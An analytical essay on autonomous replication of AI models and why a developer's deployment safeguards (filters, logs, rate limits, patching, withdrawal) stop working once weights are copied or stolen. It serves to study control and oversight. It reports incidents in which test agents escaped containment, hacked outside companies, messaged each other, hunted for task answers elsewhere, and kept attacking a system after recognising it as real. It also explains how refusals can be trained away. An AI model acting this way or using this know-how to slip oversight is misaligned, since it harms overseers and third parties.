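# Autonomous replication as the point where deployment safeguards stop applying

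## The argument and the terms it uses

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to set up working copies of itself on new machines without human help. Evaluators have tested AI models for it since 2023, and some developers have treated it as a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or government requires stronger precautions. The worry is that people would lose control of such a system. A company that runs an AI model for the public can watch how people use it, close accounts, correct faults and take the model offline. These measures would not work on a system that ran on other people's machines and covered its own costs.

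Whether the worry applies to a particular model depends a good deal on which machine does what.

### What runs where

Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an AI assistant to find a cheaper flour supplier and write to the best candidates. The assistant is built around a model, which consists of a file of numbers called weights that the developer produced by training. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Running it is called inference, and here it means that chips in a data centre use the weights to process the baker's text and produce more text. Because the model only produces text, a second program, called the scaffold, carries out the actions. When the model's output contains a request to search the web, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the model's next input and runs the model again. This repeats until the emails are sent.

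Usage varies a little. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) calls the software that drives this cycle the "harness" and uses "scaffold" only for the tools and memory attached to it. ARC Evals, the evaluation team whose work the replication argument comes from, used "scaffolding" for the whole program and "agent" for the program and model together.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls or contracts for, and users reach the model over a network. The scaffold may run on the baker's laptop, but at every step it sends a request to the developer's servers, and it stalls if no answer comes back. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights as a file. The baker can download it and run both the model and the scaffold in the back office, where the developer can't see the exchange or stop it. Not all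 open-weight models are weak. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should decide about such releases, estimates that open-weight models take a few months to catch up with closed ones.

A replica is a running copy of the system with its own copy of the weights and scaffold. If the bakery's assistant copied only its scaffold to a second laptop, the copy would still depend on the developer to run the model at every step, and the developer could cut off both laptops at once.

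### The four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Deployment safeguards, the measures a developer applies to a model in use, work through the developer's control of the running model.
2. A system that copies itself to other machines and keeps itself going there has left that control.
3. Nothing that anyone can do afterwards reliably restores it.
4. Strong precautions must therefore be in place before a model has the ability.

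Few people dispute that a developer can control a model it hosts. The developer of the baker's assistant can log the requests, ban the account, swap in corrected weights overnight or switch the service off, because each request arrives at a machine the developer runs. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, describe a milder case in which control also depends on who runs the systems. As a company's agents move from its internal systems to shared platforms and then to the open internet, other parties hold more of the controls that matter. Those agents still have an owner who can turn them off, but a replica on a stranger's server might not.

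The argument depends heavily on the phrase "keeps itself going". A copy on a rented server runs only until the rent runs out. If a human accomplice pays the bill, the police have a person to look for, and the system is not really autonomous. Only a system that can pay for its computing power, or steal it, can outlast the people who started it, and one that earns more than its upkeep can spend the surplus on further copies. Copying the files is a smaller part of this than securing the computing power. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on testing models for risk, defines self-replication more narrowly: an agent deploys a complete, working replica (weights, application code and the software environment they run in) on other machines without human supervision. A model could meet that definition on machines that somebody else pays for and stop running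 when the payments end, so a result about self-replication in this sense is weak evidence for the second step.

The claim that nothing restores control is the boldest of the four, and readers can easily accept more of it than they mean to. It is almost true by definition for the developer acting alone, who can withdraw the hosted version but cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. For cloud companies, network operators and the police, it is a prediction that they would fail to regain control. The conclusion about timing depends on that prediction, because if outsiders could reliably remove the copies, a developer could safely wait and see.

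### The 2023 definition

ARC Evals, which began as a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023. The testers told GPT-4 that it was running on a cloud server, let it execute code and delegate tasks to new copies of itself, and gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. They then checked whether it could make plausible plans and carry out the individual steps, and found it ineffective at this.

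On its website at the time, ARC Evals described autonomous replication as an AI's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing resources, and use them to make more copies of itself. The team intended a finding that a model lacked this ability to serve as a "safety argument", a simple, experimentally testable case that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Once a model could replicate, its developer would need a different argument. ARC Evals suggested, for example, that the developer could show that it restricts what the AI can do and has security strong enough to stop anyone stealing it, or that the AI is demonstrably aligned, meaning it reliably acts as its developers and users intend.

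The fuller statement came later in 2023, in what ARC Evals announced as its first public report. The team posted the report again that December under its new name, METR. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, widened the idea to autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. On their definition a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these things by itself:

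- make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The phrase "to the extent that" makes ARA a matter of degree, but "all" requires every ability, so a system that installs itself perfectly but cannot earn any money falls short. Anyone who uses ARA as a threshold has to decide how much of each ability is enough.

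Hjalmar Wijk, a co-author of the report, tried to define this threshold in *Autonomous replication and adaptation* (2023), a rough proposal he put forward in his own name. The system starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a computer to run code on, some money, and a copy of its own weights and scaffold. It meets the threshold if it can fund and create replicas from there and become plausibly resilient to people trying to shut it down. It must also cope with changes that might be expected over a year, such as a website it relied on closing, banks tightening their identity checks, or a cloud provider blocking agents of its kind. It need not survive changes as large as a new internet protocol that admits only verified humans. As a rough guide, it has to withstand changes that would cost society well under a billion dollars to make.

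A test result may not hold later, because whether a system meets the definition depends on outside conditions that keep changing. A system that could fund itself in 2023 might not be able to in 2026, against defenders with their own AI tools.

### Why copies make risk hard to bound

ARC Evals chose to focus on autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) because it affects every other estimate of risk. An evaluator who tests a hosted model can predict what it will do in use with some confidence, because users will have about as much time and similar tools, and the developer can stop the service if the estimate turns out wrong. Kinniment and colleagues argued that if a system is capable of ARA, the evaluator has to consider what it might accomplish with "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies".

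They considered several routes to harm. Copies could spend their earnings on more copies and faster computation, retrain themselves, write better scaffolds and perhaps train more capable successors. They might work specifically on the skills needed for a catastrophe, such as designing biological weapons. Even without improving, a large population of copies could do damage by ordinary methods such as ransomware, blackmail and paying people to commit crimes. A person who released the system on purpose could use any of these routes, and so could a system acting on its own aims. A model's failure at a dangerous task in the laboratory is then much weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, because the model running two years later may not be the one that was tested.

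This point is about what evaluators can know and is not a forecast. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that placing bounds on a system's capabilities "may become significantly more difficult", but they didn't estimate how many copies a system could support. Wijk went a little further, noting that a fraction of the cybercrime or outsourcing industry could come to billions of dollars, but that figure doesn't measure how likely a system is to capture the revenue. To run a million copies of a large model, a system would need enough hardware for all of them, which it would have to rent or take from someone who had failed to secure it.

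The same uncertainty explains the word "before" in the argument's conclusion. A model could gain the ability without anyone noticing. Kinniment and colleagues pointed out that further training, better scaffolds or tools made for AI agents could each make an existing model a more capable agent. They also thought their tests gave poor assurance about the next generation of models unless developers ran intermediate tests during training. If a developer waits for a clear demonstration, the weights may already have been out for months.

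Companies have since included the idea in their policies. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), past versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed autonomous replication as a capability to track, with corresponding safeguards. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated similar documents during 2025. The 2026 paper on hacking also reports that language models broke into computers and replicated in tests, which GPT-4 was nowhere near doing.

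### Leaked and stolen weights

Kinniment and colleagues stated explicitly in their 2023 definition that a system can meet the ARA threshold without being able to extract its own weights or otherwise break free of its developer. They wanted the threshold to bound the risk even if someone had leaked or stolen the weights.

Suppose a developer tests a model and finds that it can do everything on the list but could never get past the company's own security. If the definition included escape, the model would fall below the threshold, and the developer could report that replication was not a concern. Then an employee sells the file, or a foreign intelligence service copies it. The model is now on an unmonitored server with a scaffold and a little money, which is Wijk's starting position, and it still has all the abilities the test found. An assurance based on the model's inability to escape would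 no longer hold, while one based on its inability to survive outside would.

A thief who takes the file can retrain the model to remove its refusals and bring it closer to the limit of its abilities. For a similar reason, when the agents in the 2023 tests declined a task, the human overseers rewrote the refusal and let the run continue. They wanted to find out what the model could do, regardless of what it was inclined to do.

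Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is how likely it is that someone, or the system itself, gets a copy of the weights out of the developer's custody, meaning its exclusive possession of the file. The second is whether the system could sustain itself once a copy was out, and ARA measures only this. Better security makes it less likely that a copy gets out but doesn't change a model's ARA capability. With an open-weight model, the developer has already given up custody, so any reassurance has to come from the model's inability to sustain itself or from other people's ability to stop it.

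A model can also break out of a test without replicating itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had hacked the infrastructure around the test, broken containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called it the first real-world case of loss of control. But a model can attack an outside company while inference still runs on its developer's machines, and the developer can then still switch it off. Such an incident is strong evidence about containment and hacking skill, but much weaker evidence about whether a system could pay for its own servers.

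### Two objections

Some critics deny that replication is irreversible. They argue that control could be restored after the developer has lost it, because copies need hardware, accounts and money, all of which other people control. On this view, cloud companies, police and defenders with good AI of their own could find the copies and shut down enough of them.

Others accept that some copies might survive but doubt that this would be decisive. They argue that rogue copies would have to hide from the authorities and run on far less computing power than the leading developers have, while people would deliberately give far more sensitive tasks to other models that might be no better aligned. Some of these critics add that ARA was meant as a concrete benchmark for evaluators, and that people later mistook it for a prediction of how things would go wrong.

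## What each deployment safeguard needs in order to work

The idea that safeguards depend on the developer's control of the running model comes from earlier writing about human users who download models. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described a model as both information, which its holder can copy and pass on, and a tool that people can use. A developer that keeps the file and lets people use the tool over a network can control how they interact with the model. Shevlane called this structured access and compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

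Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model or into the access procedure, for example by vetting applicants. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Without them, use controls fail, because a user who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its restrictions. A developer also can't take the weights back after sharing them, or stop the recipient from sharing them further.

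In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommended ways for a developer to respond when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous: restrict particular users, cap how often people can use the model, remove features, forbid some uses, or shut the model down. They addressed this advice only to developers of models like GPT-4, where the developer or another upstream party controls access, and called the same restrictions largely unenforceable for open-source models. They also considered a hypothetical model that spreads like a worm, copying itself to other data centres, and thought the developer would then probably have no control over the copies. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), repeats the recommendations and adds that developers need continuous logging and thresholds for acting on what they find.

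None of these works tested the claim by experiment, but it is easy enough to check against each safeguard in turn.

### Filters and logs

An input or output filter is a separate program that scans text entering or leaving the model and can block it. Anthropic put smaller AI systems called classifiers around Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a blocked request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to trigger on many requests that were probably harmless. This frustrates legitimate users, but it leaves a safety margin, so a prompt that gets past the classifiers will usually unlock something minor.

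The classifiers are separate from Fable's weights and work because every request has to pass through them to reach the model. A replica could run without them, and even if someone copied the classifiers too, whoever controlled the new machine could switch them off. The filter is imperfect even on a hosted model, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. But the developer can improve the filter on a model it hosts, which it can't do on a copy.

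Logging lets the developer catch problems after the event by storing prompts and answers and searching them for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5 to study and counter jailbreaks, although it lost some goodwill with customers as a result. The developer gets no such records from a replica running on a server outside its control.

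Some monitoring still works after a model has replicated. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to follow news reports, user complaints and incident databases as well as their own logs, and to keep testing models after release. A developer could learn from the news that a copy was running, but it would learn late, and probably from the damage the copy had done. It could also test its own copy of the weights to estimate what the other copy could do.

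### Usage policies, rate limits and identity checks

A usage policy is a contract, so to enforce it the developer needs a customer who has agreed to it, evidence of a breach, and an account to close. Shevlane described how OpenAI sorted the uses of GPT-3 into those it considered safe, those it disallowed, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. Developers can also ban whole groups of customers. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But someone who steals a model hasn't agreed to the policy, and a replica has no account to close. The developer could sue a thief it identified, but a lawsuit doesn't by itself stop the copy from running.

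Rate limits cap the number of requests in a given time. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become useful, including to people running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government, so the company restores the old cap. It can do this because the prompts arrive at its own servers. If the model runs on a private server, only the hardware limits the number of requests.

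Identity checks require a login and reliable information about the person behind it, which developers don't always have. In June 2026 Anthropic had no dependable way to check a customer's nationality in real time. AI companies now have to consider whether they need such controls, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the aftermath by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Nobody logs in with the developer to use a copy on someone else's machine. A cloud company may check who rents the machine, but the developer can't operate that check.

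### Patching, rollback and withdrawal

A developer can patch a hosted model by changing the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer's software adds to every conversation), improving a filter, or replacing the weights. The developer makes these changes on its own servers, so later requests get the corrected version whether or not the user wants it.

Ordinary software on a private computer often fetches its own updates, but a file of weights can't. Anthropic can't update a Claude model as it would conventional software and has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Whoever held the old file would have to obtain the new one and choose to install it, and a system trying to avoid correction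 would have no reason to do so.

To roll back a model, the developer must have kept an earlier version that it trusts. Withdrawal can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to part of a data centre, or destroying the model's files, and the developer must be willing to do it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, before many other products relied on either. They worried that companies would hesitate more once their models were part of other people's systems. A copy elsewhere would survive all of these steps, and a developer that destroyed its own files would lose its best means of studying what the copy could do.

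| Safeguard | Who operates it | What it depends on | On a copy run on someone else's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Developer, sometimes with a cloud partner | All traffic passing through the filter | Absent, or in the hands of whoever controls the machine |
| Logging and monitoring | Developer, or whoever hosts the model | Access to prompts and answers, and permission to keep them | No logs reach the developer; news reports and tests on its own copy remain |
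| Usage policy and account bans | Developer | A contract, evidence of a breach and an account to close | No contract and no account |
| Rate limits | Developer | Requests arriving at servers it controls | Only the hardware sets a limit |
| Identity checks | Developer, or a partner that sells access | A login and reliable information about the user | No login with the developer |
| Patching | Developer | Power to replace the system prompt, filter or weights in use | The old version runs until the holder chooses to replace it |
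| Rollback | Developer | A stored earlier version, and control of the machines in use | The holder would need the earlier weights and a reason to install them |
| Full withdrawal | Developer, with any partners that host the model | Control of every machine that runs the model, or contracts covering them | The hosted service ends and the copy keeps running |

### Refusals and values in the weights

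A model's trained habits are a partial exception. Developers train models to refuse some requests and to act on certain values. Training shapes the weights, so copies of the weights keep these habits. If the bakery's assistant refuses to write ransomware, a copy of it on a hijacked server will tend to refuse too. The habit also won't wear off by itself. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that a deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own.

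The persistence of trained-in restrictions came up as a complaint at a hearing in the Pentagon dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports a worry that Claude might contain restrictions the government didn't know about. Anthropic's lawyer disputed this.

Whoever holds the weights can train away a model's refusals. Shevlane noted that users of open-source models can retrain them to learn abilities that the developer purposely left out. Removing refusals is probably easier, because the model already has the ability. Refusals are often trained through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. O'Brien and colleagues noted that this method steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability. Neither work measured how much retraining it would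 take to bring the capability back.

Shevlane also collected some technical ways to protect a model that runs on other people's hardware:

- The developer can train a smaller model on the original's outputs and release only that one, which conceals the original's structure and responds less well to further training.
- It can add extra weights that leave performance alone until someone alters them, and then ruin it.
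- It can train the model to work well only with a secret key, which protected hardware can store.

These methods might delay a thief who had only the file. A system copying itself from a machine where the key was in use might be able to copy the key too, unless the hardware prevented it. Shevlane expected control of local copies to be an "uphill struggle" and gave the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Because its answers were often offensive, Microsoft researchers published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but determined users could find substitute code online.

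A copy running outside the developer's control also misses later fixes to its safeguards. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. Anthropic trained a new classifier and reported before the end of the month that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The technique would have kept working on a copy outside Anthropic.

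The protection that refusals give depends on who made the copy. If someone carelessly runs a leaked model unmodified, it will still decline many harmful requests, but a criminal has a motive to retrain it. If the system copied itself against its developer's wishes, its training has already failed in one important way, so its remaining refusals deserve less trust.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

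In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, on a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

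OpenAI needed the rollback because its tests had missed the fault. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Deployment safeguards matter partly because testing misses faults like this one, which the developer then has to correct after release.

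If someone had copied the updated weights on the Saturday and run them on a rented server, OpenAI would still have discovered the problem, since its own users were complaining. But the new system prompt would have gone only to ChatGPT, because the operator of the rented server decides what instructions the copy receives. On Monday OpenAI would have restored the earlier weights on its own machines, while the copy went on flattering people. The operator could have chosen to write a better system prompt, but could not have rolled back without the earlier weights.

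### The US access order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of trusted organisations could use. Three days later, the US government, which had learned of the Amazon technique, sent Anthropic an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

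Anthropic could shut off both models centrally, but it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Some customers reached the models through cloud companies, so Anthropic needed those companies' help too. LBC (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions". According to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, a restriction based on nationality became a global outage because the models ran on a shared cloud service.

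On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in practice a list of approved users (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier in place. Anthropic had objected to the order throughout, and its tests showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The case is therefore better evidence of what a government can achieve through a developer than of how dangerous Fable 5 was.

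The order would have had much less effect on a company abroad that already had the Fable 5 weights on its own servers. Anthropic would have closed accounts the company didn't need, and Amazon would have revoked access to a cloud the company wasn't using. A list of approved users would have made no difference, because the company could run the model without logging in to Anthropic's service. The new classifier would have protected only Anthropic's servers. The US government could have threatened the company with penalties if it had jurisdiction, but it could no longer have restricted the company's use of the model by sending a letter to Anthropic. Penalties would not have worked against a replica that had no owner, because there would have been nobody to threaten.

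### When a customer runs the model

A developer can lose much of this control even if the model is never stolen and never escapes. Hosting the model through a cloud partner adds a step, as the request to Amazon showed. Because other companies may host a model, O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to record who has access to each model, how they access it, and on whose machines it runs.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through platforms that Anthropic's partners provide. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of this protection. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see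 the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court called it a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic can't enforce the policy by technical means or read the Pentagon's prompts. It also can't alter the model or shut it down. It can offer a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

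When the US government decided in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove them. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers on the day it was told to. The Pentagon wanted an orderly changeover, which explains much of the difference, but as the customer it also had to remove the products itself.

Most of these facts come from Anthropic's own evidence, and the company had an interest in showing that it had no hidden access. The government had the opposite interest, but it didn't rebut the evidence and backed away from its earlier claim about a back door. The litigation continues. The California court ruled mostly for Anthropic in August 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the company's challenge under a separate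 law in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

Claude Gov has an owner who knows where it is and can turn it off, unlike an autonomous replica. Anthropic's influence over it after delivery depends mainly on agreements. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers require any partner with access to the weights to carry out corrections when asked. This works with partners that accept such terms. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company kept two restrictions.

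The loss of one model can also weaken the safeguards on another. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the weights of one company's most powerful model leak, and people use it to develop attacks on the filters of a second company's more capable hosted model. The second company catches some of the attacks but can't fix the filters fast enough, and its model begins giving out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. Although its own weights never leaked, the company withdraws the model from all users.

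## Which control has been lost: the service, the weights or the means to stop the system

Suppose a bakery's AI assistant is writing fake invoices in the bakery's name, and a server the baker has never heard of is sending them. "The assistant has escaped" could describe three quite different situations.

The server may hold only the scaffold, which still calls the developer's hosted model at every step. The agent is acting where it shouldn't, but the developer controls the service and can stop the invoices by closing the account.

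If somebody has stolen the weights and is running the model on a server, the developer has lost control of the weights and can't stop the model. The person paying for the server could still turn it off.

Or the system may be paying for its own servers and replacing any it loses. One person's decision would then not be enough to stop it, because someone would have to find every copy.

The number of machines involved is a poor guide to which kind of control has been lost. Scaffolds running on a hundred hijacked laptops could look like a worm (malicious software that spreads by copying itself), but if they all used one account, the developer could stop them at once by closing that account. A criminal could also install a stolen model on a hundred servers by hand, without the model replicating itself. It is more useful to ask where inference runs, and then who would have to act to stop it.

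Closing an account does not always fully stop the system either. The developer first has to identify the account. If the scaffold can also call a second model, perhaps an open-weight one on the same machine, it could continue with that model. The agent may also have left things behind on other people's computers.

### The July 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a model acting outside its developer's systems while the developer still ran it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its public products have, on machines that should have had no internet access. Agents working on separate tasks found ways to get online and leave messages for one another. OpenAI's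 models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these looked for the answers on other companies' systems. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face. Over the following days they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and removed the intruder before learning who it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that staff closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. In response to a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs. It linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July. In a later update,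 OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. It also paused part of its training of new models.

OpenAI could do all this because it had the weights. The agents had been active on other companies' machines for days, but they depended on a model that OpenAI was running, so ending the runs cut them off. Administrator access to a cluster might be a step towards stealing weights, but OpenAI does not report in its account that any were copied.

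Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had instructed the models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* pointed out. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began. It states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the incidents.

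The models responded differently to signs that a target was real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued anyway, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model reached the same conclusion and stopped by itself. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's own security removed it. Cutting off the model halfway through that hour would not have removed the software. Hugging Face likewise had to clean its own servers, whatever OpenAI did.

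The Mythos 5 run also provides a little evidence about whether a model could support itself. The model needed a phone number, tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, failed, and then found a free way around the problem. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) includes the abilities to change a failing strategy and to make money, and the model showed only the first of these. But getting the number was a side task in a hacking exercise, so the run is weak evidence of what the model could earn if that were its goal.

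Neither company reported a model running on outside machines or paying for its own computing power. Nobody knows how common such incidents are. Common Dreams reported that Jeffrey Ladish, head of Palisade Research, which studies AI systems' hacking abilities, told Reuters that other companies had probably had similar incidents without disclosing them. Monitoring can miss activity even on a developer's own machines, so a developer with full custody may still react late.

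Two members of the US Congress cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. OpenAI could have carried out such an order in July, but no developer could do so for a stolen copy of its model.

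### The custody objection

The developer's safeguards stop applying to a stolen model as soon as the thief copies its weights, even if the model can't copy itself or earn money. A critic can therefore argue that the point where deployment safeguards stop applying is the developer's loss of custody of the weights, rather than replication. On this view, a developer that saves its strongest precautions for models capable of ARA will guard its other models too lightly.

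Measurements that OpenAI made after the July incident support the critic. OpenAI tested how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it during the hacking exercise, and found that using the scaffold and system prompt from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. Neither is part of the weights, so a thief who took only the weights would get the model without them. Anthropic similarly says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in its tests. Both companies have an interest in showing that their products are safer than their test models. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, losing custody of the weights removes much of the protection, whether or not the model can replicate.

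The critic can also point to harms that don't involve replication. The theft of a model that could talk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen would be a disaster even if the model couldn't keep a server running for a week. ARC Evals allowed for leaked and stolen weights in its definition of ARA, but ARA doesn't measure everything a thief could do with them.

Defenders of the replication threshold can reply that below ARA, a leaked model is a tool that somebody has to operate. Kinniment and colleagues included some of this work in their 2023 test tasks, such as installing a model on a rented server and setting the agent to start again when the machine restarts. The operator also has to pay the bills and find a new provider if the old one closes the account. This takes time, and much of it leaves evidence. The police can arrest the operator, a government can sanction the company involved,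 and a colleague can talk a reckless enthusiast out of it. Plenty of operators would also lose interest or run out of money.

If the system can do the work of keeping itself running, finding the operator may not help. Someone might start a copy as a business, let it rent its own servers, and keep the profits. As long as the operator can shut down every copy, the police can force them to do it. But if the system has set up further copies that the operator doesn't know about, those would keep running even if the operator cooperated fully and handed over every password.

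I think the critic is right about the developer's safeguards, which end when custody does.

After ARA, no one can stop the system by putting pressure on a person. This loss is real, but narrower than the phrase "safeguards stop applying" suggests, and it matters only to the extent that such pressure works.

### Anonymous and state operators

The reply holds only if somebody can find the operator, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that this can be difficult. Its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but they could not tell whether the agents ran on a hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI supplied the answer five days later, after finding the activity on its own network. A criminal with a stolen model would not have volunteered it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had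 not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found them because it had transcripts of the runs, the earliest from April, but if the model had been stolen, the thief would have the transcripts.

Five days is a short time for an investigation, and the police might eventually have traced a careless criminal. Still, attribution generally gets harder once the weights are out. IISD, a sustainable development institute, notes in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. But an operator who wants to stay anonymous has to avoid providers that check identities and find an untraceable way to pay, which probably limits how many copies of a large model one person can run. The reply is therefore stronger against large operations than against small ones.

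When a state is operating the system, identifying it may be easier than stopping it. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had thwarted a large cyberattack carried out with Claude, and said the attackers were probably a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, banks and government agencies, Common Dreams reports. Anthropic could not arrest or punish the attackers, but it didn't need to, because it could cut off their access to the model. If they had stolen the weights, the attack could have continued even after Anthropic publicly accused them.

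Accusations alone may not achieve much. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, potentially with their government's knowledge (IBTimes UK, *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude*, 2026). Extracting a model's capabilities is different from stealing its weights, but enforcement is similarly difficult because a company can survive being accused abroad if its own government tolerates it.

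States are largely immune to arrest, and sanctions against them work slowly if at all, which leaves persuasion as the third form of pressure. A government that runs a stolen model can be threatened with retaliation or offered a deal, and it has its own reasons not to lose control of the model. So the reply holds up well for ordinary companies and careless individuals within reach of the law, but rather badly for skilled criminals, and for states it rests on the hope that diplomacy will work. Having a human operator therefore has some value, but not enough for a developer to be relaxed about losing the weights of a dangerous model that falls short of ARA.

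### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model deliberately gives up control of the weights, and its deployment safeguards never apply to downloaded copies. The developer and other companies may host the model with filters and logs, but anyone can avoid these by downloading the weights instead.

The developer's most important decision is therefore whether to publish the weights. Before publication, the developer can test or retrain the model, or delay or cancel the release. Afterwards, the developer can issue warnings and release a better version, but users can ignore both.

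UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has rated methods for making open-weight models safer. Its researchers considered two especially important, though they noted that future research could change their minds. Both have to be done before the model is published. One is to curate the training data, for example by leaving out material on dangerous subjects so that the model never learns it. The other is a full-access audit, in which testers can examine and alter the model itself before the developer decides whether to release it.

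Curating training data seems a poor defence against replication. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without making the model much worse at office work. But customers want agents to rent servers, install software and earn money online, so a model without those skills would be hard to sell. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on the audit, which has to allow more for later improvements than a test of a hosted model does. If somebody writes a much better scaffold a year after release, the developer of a hosted model can retest the model and withdraw it if necessary, but published weights will still be on thousands of computers, and their users can add the new scaffold.

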